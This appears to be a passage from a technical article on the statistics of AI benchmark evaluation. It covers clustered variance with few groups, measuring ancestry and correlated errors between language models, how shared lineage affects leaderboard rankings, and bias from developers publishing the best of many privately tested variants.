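With few documents, the pairwise estimator tends to understate the variance, as Miller's formula does. This is partly because the residuals measure distance from the benchmark's own average, which is closer to the results than the true average is, so the products are too small. If the links are spread evenly over the items, the estimated variance is too low, on average, by a fraction equal to the share of all $n^2$ products that the formula includes.

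With $G$ separate clusters of equal size, this share is $1/G$, and multiplying the variance by $G/(G-1)$ corrects for it. Overlap increases the share. When 400 questions use two of 40 documents each, the formula includes 15,600 of 160,000 products, or 9.75%, about as many as with ten separate clusters. The standard error is then about 5% too low. If each question used five documents chosen at random, the formula would include about half the products, and the standard error would be about 30% too low. An analyst can calculate the share from the list of sources and divide the variance by one minus the share.

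Even a corrected variance is a noisy estimate when there are few groups. Cameron and colleagues tested two-way clustering in simulations for the 2008 draft of their paper. With ten groups in each dimension, tests at the 5% level gave false positives 12.6% of the time, even after applying the $G/(G-1)$ correction and replacing the usual critical value of 1.96 with a larger one based on the number of groups (2.26 for ten groups). The rate was 9.2% with ten groups in one dimension and 100 in the other, and below 9% in every design with at least 20 groups in each dimension.

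Other results are similar. Colella and colleagues found a false-positive rate of about 10% in their small samples. Aronow and colleagues simulated 20 to 150 units and consider their estimator quite reliable once there are about 50 to 100. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites a usual minimum of about 50 groups and puts the false-positive rate at 8% to 12% for 11 to 20 groups. Most of these figures come from tests of regression coefficients, so they are only a rough guide for an average score. But SWE-bench Verified, with its 12 projects, is clearly in the range where clustered intervals are unreliable.

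*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) recommends bias-corrected methods or sensitivity analyses instead of conventional clustered standard errors for studies of language models with few clusters. Lin also asks authors to report the number of clusters and the intraclass correlation, which would let readers judge how serious the problem is.

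### What random effects add

Random effects can do better with few groups if their assumptions are correct. In the simulations by Cameron and colleagues, standard errors from a random-effects model did very well when the data fit the model. But when the amount of noise varied between observations, the model's false-positive rate was at least 8.5% in every design, however many groups there were. Two-way clustered standard errors worked despite the uneven noise once there were enough groups.

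In a similar comparison, Aronow and colleagues found that a random-effects model gave more precise estimates than ordinary regression with their pairwise standard errors when the model was correct. When the true relationship was slightly curved and the model assumed a straight line, its standard errors were substantially too small, while the pairwise estimator remained accurate. Random effects can also be hard to compute. For the data on military disputes, Aronow and colleagues could not get any estimates from a random-effects model after days on a university computing cluster. Computation is less of an objection for a benchmark with a few hundred items and one score per AI model, which is a much easier problem.

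The pairwise estimator's main limitation is that it describes only the benchmark at hand. It gives a standard error of about 3.7 points for the 400 questions on 40 documents, but does not estimate the variance between documents. An analyst can estimate the typical covariance of items that share a document by averaging their products. Converting that covariance into a variance between documents requires membership weights and a rule for combining documents, which are the assumptions the method was meant to avoid.

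Without that variance, it is hard to predict how precise a benchmark built from other documents would be. By contrast, the multiple-membership model, with the variances from the earlier example, predicts that adding 400 questions on 40 new documents would reduce the standard error from 3.7 to 2.6 points.

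## How alike AI models of one lineage are

Like items, AI models can belong to several groups at once. Developers usually build a new model from earlier ones, sometimes combining more than one. How strongly related models' results correlate depends on what the models have in common.

### Kinds of shared ancestry

Researchers call the numbers that training adjusts inside an AI model its weights or its parameters. The second word avoids confusion with membership weights.

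| Kind of ancestry | What the AI models share |
|---|---|
| Successive releases from one developer | Data and methods, and sometimes parameters |
| Fine-tuning | Parameters, changed by further training on new examples |
| Merging | Parameters, averaged or otherwise combined from several models |
| Distillation | Answers that a teacher model wrote and a student model learned to imitate |
| Common pretraining data | Text from the first and longest stage of training, often web pages |

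One AI model can have ancestors of several kinds. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company DeepSeek trained existing Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples made with its own R1 model. One resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, got its parameters from a Qwen model and its style of reasoning from R1, so a single family label would omit one of its ancestors.

Membership weights can represent both. Let $r_{im}$ be how much better or worse AI model $m$ does on item $i$ than its overall ability and the item's difficulty predict. Then

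$$r_{im} = \sum_f v_{mf}\,h_{if} + e_{im}, \qquad \sum_f v_{mf} = 1.$$

Here $h_{if}$ is the special strength or weakness of family $f$ on that item, $v_{mf}$ is the share of AI model $m$ assigned to that family, and $e_{im}$ is the rest. If the family effects are independent and have variance $\sigma_h^2$, two AI models $m$ and $m'$ have covariance

$$\mathrm{Cov}(r_{im}, r_{im'}) = \sigma_h^2 \sum_f v_{mf}\,v_{m'f}.$$

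Suppose the distilled model belongs half to Qwen and half to DeepSeek. Its covariance with either a pure Qwen model or R1 is then $0.5\sigma_h^2$. Its covariance with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which had the same teacher but started from Llama, is $0.25\sigma_h^2$.

The equal split between ancestors is a guess. A merged model's recipe gives the proportions, but distillation has no quantity comparable to a pupil's share of lessons from which to set a weight. As with documents, averaging also halves the family variance of a model with two ancestors, and the individual term $e_{im}$ has to account for the difference.

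### Shared mistakes

The simplest way to compare two AI models is to count how often they give the same answer. This count is misleading when both models are accurate, because there is only one right answer to agree on. On a test with four options per question, two unrelated models that each get half the questions right will agree on about 33% of them. If each gets 95% right, they will agree on 90%.

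Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, therefore looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and counted how often they chose the same wrong option. They used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 questions on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Stanford University's Helm leaderboard. They then used a regression to estimate how much each characteristic of a pair changed its rate of agreement, holding the others constant.

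| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Average agreement when both err | 42% | 60% |
| Agreement expected from random wrong answers | 13% | 33% |
| Effect of the same developer | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Effect of the same base architecture | +7.6 points | no data |
| Effect of both models being one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 points | +13.6 points |

Random choice is a weak baseline because some wrong options are tempting, and unrelated AI models would tend to choose them too. The high average agreement is therefore not in itself evidence of shared ancestry. The effects of developer and architecture are better evidence, but they are probably less certain than the reported standard errors of 0.1 to 0.5 points suggest, because each of the 349 models appears in 348 pairs. The same problem arises with countries in the data on military disputes.

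Kim and colleagues conclude from the effect of accuracy that better AI models are converging in their errors. Another explanation is that accurate models fail only on the hardest questions, which may have one especially tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key. They acknowledge that their measure doesn't account for differences in difficulty, or for wrong answers that are close to the right one. The measure also becomes noisy for accurate models, because two independent models with 95% accuracy would both be wrong on only about 35 of the 14,042 Helm questions.

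A more basic limitation of the measure is that a leaderboard scores two wrong answers zero whether or not they are the same. The precision of a comparison depends on how often two AI models are both right or both wrong on the same question. *Hidden Clones* (2026) measured this for 17 models that answer questions about images. The average correlation between their results was 0.67 within families and 0.53 across them. If shared item difficulty accounts for the 0.53, the family component is the remaining 0.14, or about 14% of the variation in results.

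Other studies found less similarity within families. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had 15 small models estimate unfamiliar quantities. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 on measures less affected by extreme items, but pairs from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than other pairs. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), errors were at first less correlated across families than within them. But two of the five families had only one model each, so those two models appeared only in cross-family pairs, and both were less accurate than average. Excluding them removed the difference in accuracy between cross-family and same-family pairs, and the study concludes that using different families barely reduces shared error.

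These results may conflict less than they seem, because "family" means different things across them. The Hugging Face data include many fine-tunes that outside developers made from a few base models, and such models can be nearly identical. However, two models from one company may have little in common except their name. A useful estimate of family resemblance therefore requires knowing how the models are related.

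### Measuring ancestry that nobody has declared

Public records of AI models' ancestry are incomplete. On Helm, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated relationship between the two. Researchers have developed methods to detect such relationships from a model's outputs or parameters.

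Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, adapted a method from population genetics that uses only outputs. Each prompt plays the part of a gene, and the first four characters of a model's continuation play the part of an allele, a variant of that gene. With 128 prompts and 32 continuations of each, the method estimates $P(a \mid g)$, the probability that a model continues prompt $g$ with characters $a$. The similarity and distance of two models are

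$$S = \frac{\sum_g\sum_a P_1(a \mid g)\,P_2(a \mid g)}{\sqrt{\sum_g\sum_a P_1(a \mid g)^2 \;\sum_g\sum_a P_2(a \mid g)^2}}, \qquad D = -\log S.$$

Suppose there is only one prompt. If one model always gives the same continuation, and the other gives that continuation half the time and a single alternative the other half, $S$ is 0.71 and $D$ is 0.35. Two models with identical probabilities have a distance of zero.

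The method largely sorted 111 open and 45 closed AI models into their known families. It also placed OPT, Pythia and one of the Falcon models close together, although different organisations had trained them separately. All three were trained on versions of Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages, so the distance reflects shared data as well as shared parameters.

In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) use parameters to test a narrower question, whether two AI models started training from independent random parameters. The test works because the order of the units inside a layer is arbitrary, so shuffling them along with their connections doesn't change what the model does. If two models are independent, the first is no more similar to the second in its original order than after a random shuffle. A fine-tuned model keeps its parent's order, so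 the original order matches far better than the shuffled ones. The share of shuffles that match at least as well as the original order gives a p-value.

Among 210 pairs of models with the Llama 2 architecture, the test found all 69 that were related. One of these pairs included a model that had been trained further on 750 billion tokens (pieces of words), more than a third of the amount used for Llama 2. But the test counts a student model as independent of its teacher, and two models trained on the same data as independent of each other, because only the starting parameters matter.

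*Spanner* (Ritch, 2026) measures the distance between models' parameters instead of testing for a relationship. It describes each layer by how that layer relates the tokens shared by all the compared models, which allows comparisons between models of different sizes and designs. The distance is an angle, from zero for identical models to about 1.57 radians (a right angle) for unrelated ones.

Ritch compared Spanner with PhyloLM on 117 models from 34 lineages. One test was to distinguish 83 known parent-child pairs from unrelated pairs, using a threshold that mistook 1% of the unrelated pairs for relatives. Another, the sibling test, took three models, two of which were more closely related to each other than to the third, and checked whether those two had the smallest distance between them. A random guess would pass the sibling test a third of the time.

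| Test | Spanner (95% interval) | PhyloLM (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Parent-child pairs found, unrelated pairs from different developers | 98.8% (95.6–100%) | 66.3% (52.0–91.2%) |
| Same, also counting unrelated pairs from one developer | 94.0% (88.2–100%) | 61.5% (48.8–74.1%) |
| Siblings, third model from another lineage | 96.4% (93.8–100%) | 70.6% (57.4–91.3%) |
| Siblings, third model from the same lineage | 95.3% (74.2–100%) | 34.1% (17.6–100%) |

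Spanner is clearly better at finding parents. The last row is much less certain than it looks. PhyloLM's result there is no better than guessing, but its interval covers most of the possible range because the 85 sets of three models come from only a few lineages. On the models from PhyloLM's publication, the two methods passed 91.0% and 88.9% of these tests. The sample is also narrow, since 87 of the 117 models are Qwen models.

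In the first test, Spanner missed only one parent-child pair, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-1B. Meta made the smaller model by removing parts of the larger one and training the rest further by distillation. A second test by Zhu and colleagues, which first matches the units of the two models, identified the layers that the smaller model inherited.

The typical distances show why neither outputs nor parameters are enough.

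| Relationship | Spanner, median | PhyloLM, median |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tunes | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Merged model and parent | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Distilled student and the base it started from | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Distilled student and teacher | 1.57 | 0.99 |
| Long further pretraining | 1.44 | 0.43 |
| Independent models from one developer | 1.57 | 0.78 |
| Independent models from different developers | 1.57 | 1.16 |

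A student model's parameters are unrelated to its teacher's, and a model's parameters are almost unrelated to its parent's after long further pretraining. The outputs in both pairs are still more alike than those of two independent models from different developers. However, PhyloLM cannot distinguish a student from an independent model by the same developer.

The rows on distillation also suggest giving the base more than half of the membership weight, because students typically remained closer to their base than to their teacher, even in their outputs. But this comparison uses 11 student-base pairs and seven student-teacher pairs, and the intervals for the two medians overlap widely.

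### Does similarity predict joint failure?

A similarity measure can be good at identifying an AI model's parent models but poor at predicting which models fail together. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, estimated the similarity of 38 AI models from their answers to 100 open-ended prompts, then tested whether it predicted shared wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks.

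Their measure is based on file compression. A compression program needs less space for two texts together if the second repeats patterns from the first. Writing $C(x)$ for the compressed size of answer $x$, and $xy$ for the two answers joined together, the distance is

$$\frac{C(xy) - \min\{C(x), C(y)\}}{\max\{C(x), C(y)\}}.$$

If two answers take up 100 and 120 bytes separately and 190 together, the distance is $90/120 = 0.75$. Two answers can appear close just because they have similar lengths or characters. Tieman and Markou therefore shuffle the bytes of every answer, repeat the calculation, and keep only the part of the original distance that the shuffled distance doesn't predict. They call this remainder generative-process diversity.

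For each pair, they also compute how often the two models give the same wrong answer, among all cases in which at least one is wrong, and correct it for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed} - \text{expected}}{1 - \text{expected}}.$$

Suppose two models each get 20% of questions wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on $0.04/0.36$, or 11%, of the questions that at least one gets wrong. If wrong answers to the same question match half the time among the other models, the two models should give the same wrong answer on 5.6% of those questions. An observed value of 20% then gives a $\kappa$ of 0.15. This correction accounts for the models' overall accuracy but not for some questions being hard for all models, so a positive $\kappa$ is not evidence of shared ancestry. Differences in $\kappa$ between pairs of models are more informative.

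More diverse pairs shared fewer wrong answers. With accuracy and similarity of meaning held fixed, the average rank correlation between diversity and $\kappa$ was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122). The correlation was negative on all ten benchmarks, but the interval excluded zero on only four. With two better measures of meaning, the average shrank to −0.128 and −0.106. Even a correlation of −0.216 corresponds to only about 5% of the remaining variation in ranks.

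The comparison with PhyloLM covered the 30 of 38 models that were still available. PhyloLM's distance did not predict shared wrong answers (a correlation of +0.017, from −0.040 to +0.073). With that distance held fixed, diversity had a correlation of −0.112 with shared wrong answers, but the interval just included zero. The contrast was clearer after Tieman and Markou removed each model's typical level from both the similarity and the failures. With the other measure held fixed, the correlation was then −0.270 (−0.402 to −0.138) for diversity and −0.023 (−0.060 to +0.015) for PhyloLM's distance.

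PhyloLM was at a disadvantage in this study because it needs a model to continue a text directly, but the services that ran these models present every prompt as a chat message. The first four characters are therefore often just the opening of a reply. Diversity doesn't identify ancestors, since it also depends on instructions and settings. The study shows that similar outputs help to predict joint failure, but not how much of that similarity is inherited.

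### Labels, membership weights or a tree

Linguists have a similar problem, because languages inherit features from common ancestors and so are not independent observations. Jäger (2026), in *Computational Typology*, reports a correlation of 0.39 between the number of speakers and the number of distinct speech sounds across 1,182 languages if each language counts as independent. After allowing for ancestry, Jäger found no evidence that the two change together as languages evolve (−0.04, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.02).

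Family labels captured only part of this dependence. They treat Spanish as equally close to Portuguese and to Greek, and they assume that languages in a young family are no more alike than those in an old one. A tree with branch lengths avoids both problems. In Jäger's statistical model, features drift randomly along the branches but tend to return to a long-run average. The covariance of two languages is then

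$$\mathrm{Cov}(x_i, x_j) = \sigma_x^2\,e^{-\lambda t_{ij}},$$

where $\sigma_x^2$ is the variance of the feature in the long run, $t_{ij}$ is the length of the path between the languages on the tree, and $\lambda$ is the rate at which resemblance fades.

Jäger compared the statistical models with Bayes factors, which measure how much more probable the data are under one model than under another. In a study of word structure in 422 languages, family labels improved the logarithm of the Bayes factor by about 169 over a model that treated the languages as independent, and adding a tree improved it by another 27. In the study of speech sounds, the gains were about 619 and 133. The labels accounted for most of the improvement, but even a gain of 27 is decisive. The models with a tree also kept the family labels, so these results support using the two together.

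For AI models, a tree has the opposite weakness to membership weights. The next table gives the covariance of several pairs of models as a share of the full family variance. It assumes that each step on the tree keeps 80% of the resemblance, that different families have separate trees, and that the distilled models have equal membership weights. A distilled model's parameters determine its label and its place on the tree.

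| Pair | Family labels | Membership weights | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Qwen base and its direct fine-tune | 1 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Two Qwen models four steps apart | 1 | 1 | 0.41 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and its Qwen base | 1 | 0.5 | 0.80 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and DeepSeek-R1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |

Membership weights can represent a second ancestor but not how far apart models within a family are. A tree can represent that distance, but it allows each model only one parent. Ritch notes that language model lineages are not trees, because merging models resembles crossing two species. Jäger's tree likewise leaves out contact between languages, such as borrowing from a neighbour, which is the closest counterpart to distillation.

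An analyst can combine the two by replacing the independent families with specific ancestors whose covariance comes from a tree. If $C_{ff'}$ is the covariance of ancestors $f$ and $f'$, then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(r_{im}, r_{im'}) = \sum_f\sum_{f'} v_{mf}\,v_{m'f'}\,C_{ff'}.$$

R1-Distill-Qwen-7B would have half its weight on its Qwen base and half on R1. Its covariance with another fine-tune of that base, one step away, would be $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$ of the full variance. This calculation requires a value for $\lambda$ and a way to measure steps. Spanner's distances could provide branch lengths for open models, but nobody has shown that shared failures change at a steady rate with distance in parameters. With only a few families on a leaderboard, the data may support only labels.

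### What remains unknown for closed AI models

Outsiders can't test a model's parameters when the company keeps them secret. Ritch could not use Spanner on three of the seven student-teacher pairs because the teacher was a closed model. Version numbers are a poor substitute, since outsiders can't tell from them whether a new release continues the previous one's training or starts from scratch.

Methods based on outputs still work, but less well. Only 14 of the 45 closed models that Yax and colleagues examined could continue a text without a chat format around it. Similar outputs are also ambiguous, because shared web data, distillation and a similar style of fine-tuning can all produce them.

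Correlated errors don't settle the matter either. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that when closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forecast the outcomes of 568 questions, their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. It compares this with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters and describes the three models as effectively a single noisy oracle. But any two sensible forecasters will be wrong in the same direction when something unlikely happens, and the models may have drawn on much of the same news.

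For closed models, the developer's name is therefore the only family label an analyst has. It is a crude label. On Helm, which includes many closed models, sharing a developer raised agreement on errors by only 2.2 points.

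## What shared lineage does to a ranking

AI models with common ancestors often fail on the same items, so a leaderboard full of relatives may seem less trustworthy than its standard errors suggest. Step by step, the argument is:

1. AI models of one lineage tend to succeed and fail on the same items.
2. Correlated results provide less information than independent ones.
3. Analysts calculate standard errors as if the entries on a leaderboard were unrelated.
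4. Therefore, leaderboard rankings are less certain than they look.

Related AI models tend to make the same mistakes, as Kim and colleagues found, although estimates of how much they have in common vary widely. This correlation reduces the information in an average over several models, but a ranking depends on the differences between models, and correlation makes estimates of those differences more precise.

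### Two entries on a fixed list

Suppose two AI models answer the same items, each score has standard error $\sigma$, and the scores have correlation $\rho$. By the earlier formula for a paired comparison, the standard error of their difference is

$$SE = \sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}.$$

With a standard error of 2 points for each score, this gives:

| Correlation between the scores | Standard error of the difference | Gap needed for significance |
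|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8 points | 5.5 points |
| 0.5 | 2.0 points | 3.9 points |
| 0.9 | 0.9 points | 1.8 points |

An analyst who treats two siblings as independent therefore makes their order look less certain than it is, which is the opposite of what the argument concludes. (Siblings also tend to have similar scores, so their order may still be unclear. A gap of half a point is not significant even at a correlation of 0.9.)

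The variance of the difference between a Qwen model and a Llama model depends only on those two models, so it is the same whether the leaderboard lists two other Qwen models or 50. Because the two families' special strengths don't cancel, the item-by-item differences vary more, and a paired standard error measures that variation directly.

A fixed list of AI models tested on the same items therefore needs no correction for lineage, as long as the comparisons are paired. The argument for a correction does hold for some quantities that combine several related models, such as an average over models or a count of the entries ranked above a rival.

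### Claims about AI models in general

Suppose a study tries a new prompting method on 40 AI models. Scores improve by an average of 2 points, with a standard deviation of 5 points across models. If the 40 models are independent, the standard error of the average improvement is $5/\sqrt{40}$, or about 0.8 points, and the improvement is statistically significant.

Now suppose that the models come from five families of eight, and that the improvements of two members of the same family have a correlation of 0.8. The design effect formula applies as before, with AI models in place of items and families in place of documents. The effective number of AI models is

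$$\frac{40}{1 + 7 \times 0.8} = 6.1.$$

The standard error rises to 2.0 points, about as large as the improvement. Testing more members of the same five families could not raise the effective number above $5/0.8$, or 6.25. Adding a sixth family with eight members would raise it to 7.3.

The effective number of models falls further when families differ in size. If one family has 20 of the 40 models and the other four have five each, it is 3.9. Giving every family the same weight in the average brings it back to 6.0 but, as with clusters of items, changes the population that the average describes.

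The 0.8 in this example measures how similar models in the same family are in their improvement, the quantity the study averages. It is not the correlation between two models' results on the same items. Two models from the same family could fail on nearly the same items and still respond differently to a new prompt, so evidence of shared mistakes is not enough to calculate an effective number of AI models.

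Leaderboards can contain far fewer distinct models than entries. In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) analysed 1,000 open models from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard and found 869 distinct checkpoints (saved versions of a model's parameters) and only 50 combinations of base family and size. They warn that this redundancy inflates any quantity counted over models, and they repeated their model-level calculations without duplicates. For example, 22% of the 50 best models overall were not among the 50 best in science and mathematics, and this rose to 28.8% without the duplicates. Removing exact copies is still only a small correction, because hundreds of the remaining models are closely related.

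The same reasoning applies to claims about developers. Suppose developer A's eight current models beat developer B's eight on average. If the claim is only about these 16 models, the uncertainty comes from the items, and a paired comparison of the two averages is enough. If the claim is that A's next generation will also be better, there is only one observation per developer, because eight models from the same generation can't show how much one generation differs from the next.

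A pattern can remain after accounting for shared ancestry. Jäger estimated correlations separately between and within language families, and found that the placement of affixes and the placement of adpositions (prepositions and postpositions) were positively correlated between families (95% interval 0.49 to 0.86). An analyst could check in the same way whether a prompting method that helps larger AI models more does so between model families as well as within them.

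### The rank of a rival

Suppose a rival competes with five siblings, each of which has an even chance of scoring above it. If the five outcomes are independent, the number of siblings above the rival has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{5 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}$, or about 1.1 places. If all five always finish on the same side of the rival, the standard deviation is 2.5 places. In both cases, an average of 2.5 siblings score above the rival.

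Real leaderboards fall between these limits. The five outcomes are never quite independent, even if the siblings have nothing special in common, because each outcome compares a sibling with the same rival. If the rival happens to do well on the chosen items, it passes several siblings at once. When all six entries are equally good and equally correlated, the rival is equally likely to finish in any of the six positions.

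| Assumption | Standard deviation of the rival's rank | Chance that the rival is first or last of the six |
|---|---|---|
| Five independent outcomes | 1.1 places | 6% |
| Six equally correlated scores | 1.7 places | 33% |
| Siblings' scores correlated at 0.9 with each other and 0.5 with the rival's | 2.2 places | about 70% |
| Siblings always move together | 2.5 places | 100% |

Simulating every entry's score separately produces the result in the second row, so a rank interval based on it would be too narrow for a rival facing a block of siblings. An analyst can fix this without family labels by drawing a new set of items and recalculating every AI model's score on that same set, which preserves the correlations between the scores.

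A model's rank also depends on how many related models the leaderboard lists. If a developer adds four near-copies of a model that outranks a rival, the rival drops four more places, although no better lineage has appeared. Copies can also rank far apart on a crowded leaderboard. Paquin and Jain found seven pairs of duplicate checkpoints whose accuracy differed by no more than 0.1%. The median gap within a pair was one place, but one pair was 11 places apart.

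### Item difficulties from an unbalanced pool

Some methods estimate each item's difficulty from the results of a pool of AI models, then use the estimates to weight the items or select a shorter test. If one model family dominates the pool, an item that its models often fail will look hard in general.

Let $h_{if}$ again be the special strength or weakness of family $f$ on item $i$, with variance $\sigma_h^2$, and let $s_f$ be the family's share of the pool. The pool's average result on item $i$ then includes $\sum_f s_f h_{if}$, which has variance

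$$\sigma_h^2 \sum_f s_f^2.$$

With five equal families, the squared family shares sum to 0.2. If one family makes up 80% of the pool and four others make up 5% each, the sum is 0.65, equivalent to about one and a half equal families. Adding more AI models in the same proportions doesn't reduce the sum.

A plain average doesn't use item difficulties, so none of this affects it. A method that gives more weight to hard items is biased against the dominant family, because that family's own failures determine which items count as hard. A method that discards the items most of the pool fails is biased in the family's favor.

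Paquin and Jain consider the redundancy in their pool harmless for estimating difficulty. They report a correlation of 0.992 between difficulty estimates from two random halves of their 1,000 AI models. However, random halves contain largely the same families, so the estimates would agree closely even if they were specific to those families. A stricter test would estimate the difficulties from some families and check them on others.

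*Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) studied family-specific difficulty directly, using five older benchmarks and models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi families. For every item, Zheng and Yang estimated how much better or worse each family did than its abilities would predict. They made these estimates separately in two halves of the data that shared no model owners. The typical correlation between the halves was 0.31 to 0.59, depending on the benchmark, so the family effects are partly stable.

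Zheng and Yang then kept the half of the items on which families differed least, while preserving the mix of topics and difficulty levels. They chose these items using the results of one group of owners' AI models, then used them to rank the other group's models. The overall ranking hardly changed. But among pairs of models from different families that scored within one point of each other, 31% to 47% changed order on four of the five benchmarks, compared with 11% to 25% when the same number of items was chosen at random. On the fifth benchmark, WinoGrande, the two rates were about equal.

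This shows that choosing items related to family strengths can reverse a close comparison between families. It is an upper-end case, because Zheng and Yang selected items for this property, whereas an unbalanced pool favors such items only partly and by accident. Some of the effect was unrelated to families, since close pairs from the same family also changed order about 10 percentage points more often with these items than with random ones.

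Checks by benchmark builders have found smaller effects. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of grammar and translation in many languages, chose items with the help of AI models from five families, then tested each family on items chosen without its own member. On those items, OpenAI's models scored 0.014 lower on grammar and Google's 0.022 higher, on a scale from −1 to 1. Both differences are within the sampling noise of 0.03 to 0.04 for a single model.

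*RankLLM* (2026) weights questions by difficulty, which it calculates from the failures of 30 AI models. A single model family accounted for more than 90% of the difficulty on only 246 of 35,550 questions, but that count excludes questions where one family accounted for half of the difficulty. The obvious precaution is to use models from several families. *Anchor Points* (2023), which predicts an AI model's results from a few items and the results of other models, found that such mixed pools generally gave the best predictions.

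### The best of many private variants

A developer can test many versions of an AI model and publish only the one with the highest score. Part of that score is luck, because the highest of several noisy scores has usually been raised by noise.

Suppose $k$ variants are equally good, each score has standard error $\sigma$, and any two scores have correlation $\rho$. The shared part of the noise moves all the variants up or down together, so only the rest, with standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}$, can put one ahead of another. On average the best score is too high by

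$$\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}\;m_k,$$

where $m_k$ is the expected maximum of $k$ independent draws from a standard normal distribution. For 27 variants, $m_k$ is about 2.0. With a standard error of 2 points, the winner's score is too high by 4.0 points if the variants are independent, 2.9 points at a correlation of 0.46 and 1.3 points at 0.9. Close resemblance between siblings therefore *reduces* the error from selection, since there is little to gain from choosing between near-copies.

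The best-documented case comes from Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous answers and the platform converts the votes into scores. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, identified 27 private variants that Meta tested there in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4. They also submitted two identical copies of a model themselves. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. (Several of the authors work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.)

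LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that every developer may test as many variants as capacity allows. It also pointed out that the two copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so the difference between them was ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer who publishes only the best score is exploiting that noise.

The two sides also disagree about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated the gain from private testing but reported inconsistent figures, about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. LMArena objected that these gains depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differ, and estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The objection is sound, and if the variants do differ in quality, part of the gain from picking the best is a real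 improvement.

LMArena added that the bias disappears as new votes arrive. If the old votes still count, an equal number of new votes only halves the bias. The platform, now called Arena, still allows private testing of several variants. It shares the results privately with the developer and marks a score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after the public release, according to its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026. A benchmark with fixed items has no equivalent of new votes, so the bias remains.

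The variant on the leaderboard may also differ from the one the public can use. LMArena described the Llama 4 entry as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and criticised Meta for not making this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025).

### How many hidden variants a lead can survive

Outsiders rarely know how many variants a developer tested. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) therefore calculate how many tested variants it would take for a published lead to stop being significant.

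Their statistical model rescales all scores to have a variance of 1. Variant $v$ of the developer and a fixed rival $q$ have the scores

$$S_v = \mu_v + \sqrt{\rho_b}\,Z + \sqrt{\rho_w - \rho_b}\,F + \sqrt{1-\rho_w}\,\varepsilon_v,$$

$$S_q = \mu_q + \sqrt{\rho_b}\,Z + \sqrt{1-\rho_b}\,\varepsilon_q.$$

The $\mu$ terms are the true abilities. $Z$ is the effect of item difficulty, which all AI models share. $F$ is an effect shared only by the developer's variants, and the $\varepsilon$ terms are separate noise. $Z$, $F$ and the $\varepsilon$ terms are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Two variants then have correlation $\rho_w$ (within the family), and a variant and the rival have correlation $\rho_b$ (between families).

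The leaderboard shows only the best variant's lead, $M = \max_v S_v - S_q$. Item difficulty cancels, so any one variant's lead has variance $2(1-\rho_b)$. If no variant is truly better than the rival, a large $M$ is most likely when they all exactly match it, so Yang and Chen base the test on this case.

The $k$ leads have two things in common, the family effect and the rival's noise. Call their combined contribution $G$, which has variance $1 + \rho_w - 2\rho_b$. For a given value of $G$, the leads are independent, so the probability that all of them stay below $m$ is one probability raised to the power $k$. Averaging over $G$ gives

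$$\Pr(M \le m) = \mathbb{E}\big[\Phi(x)^k\big], \qquad x = \frac{m-G}{\sqrt{1-\rho_w}},$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The significance threshold is the value of $m$ that makes this probability 95%, so that variants no better than the rival exceed it at most 5% of the time. For 27 variants and $\rho_b = 0.5$, it is as follows.

| Correlation between variants | Lead needed, in standard errors | Equivalent number of independent variants |
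|---|---|---|
| No selection (one variant) | 1.64 | 1 |
| 0.86 | 2.31 | 4.8 |
| 0.71 | 2.54 | 9.2 |
| 0.56 | 2.68 | 14.0 |
| 0.42 | 2.77 | 18.5 |
| Unknown (Bonferroni correction) | 2.90 | 27 |

(The threshold without selection is 1.64 rather than 1.96 because the test only asks whether the developer is ahead.)

An outsider knows neither the number of variants nor their correlation, so Yang and Chen report a sensitivity curve. For each assumed correlation, the curve gives the largest number of variants at which the lead is still significant. On the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, the top entry was 2.61 standard errors ahead of the next entry from another developer. Its curve includes these points:

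| Assumed minimum correlation | Variants the lead can survive | Same, allowing for errors in the estimated inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 13 | 7 |
| 0.56 | 17 | 8 |
| 0.71 | 30 | 11 |
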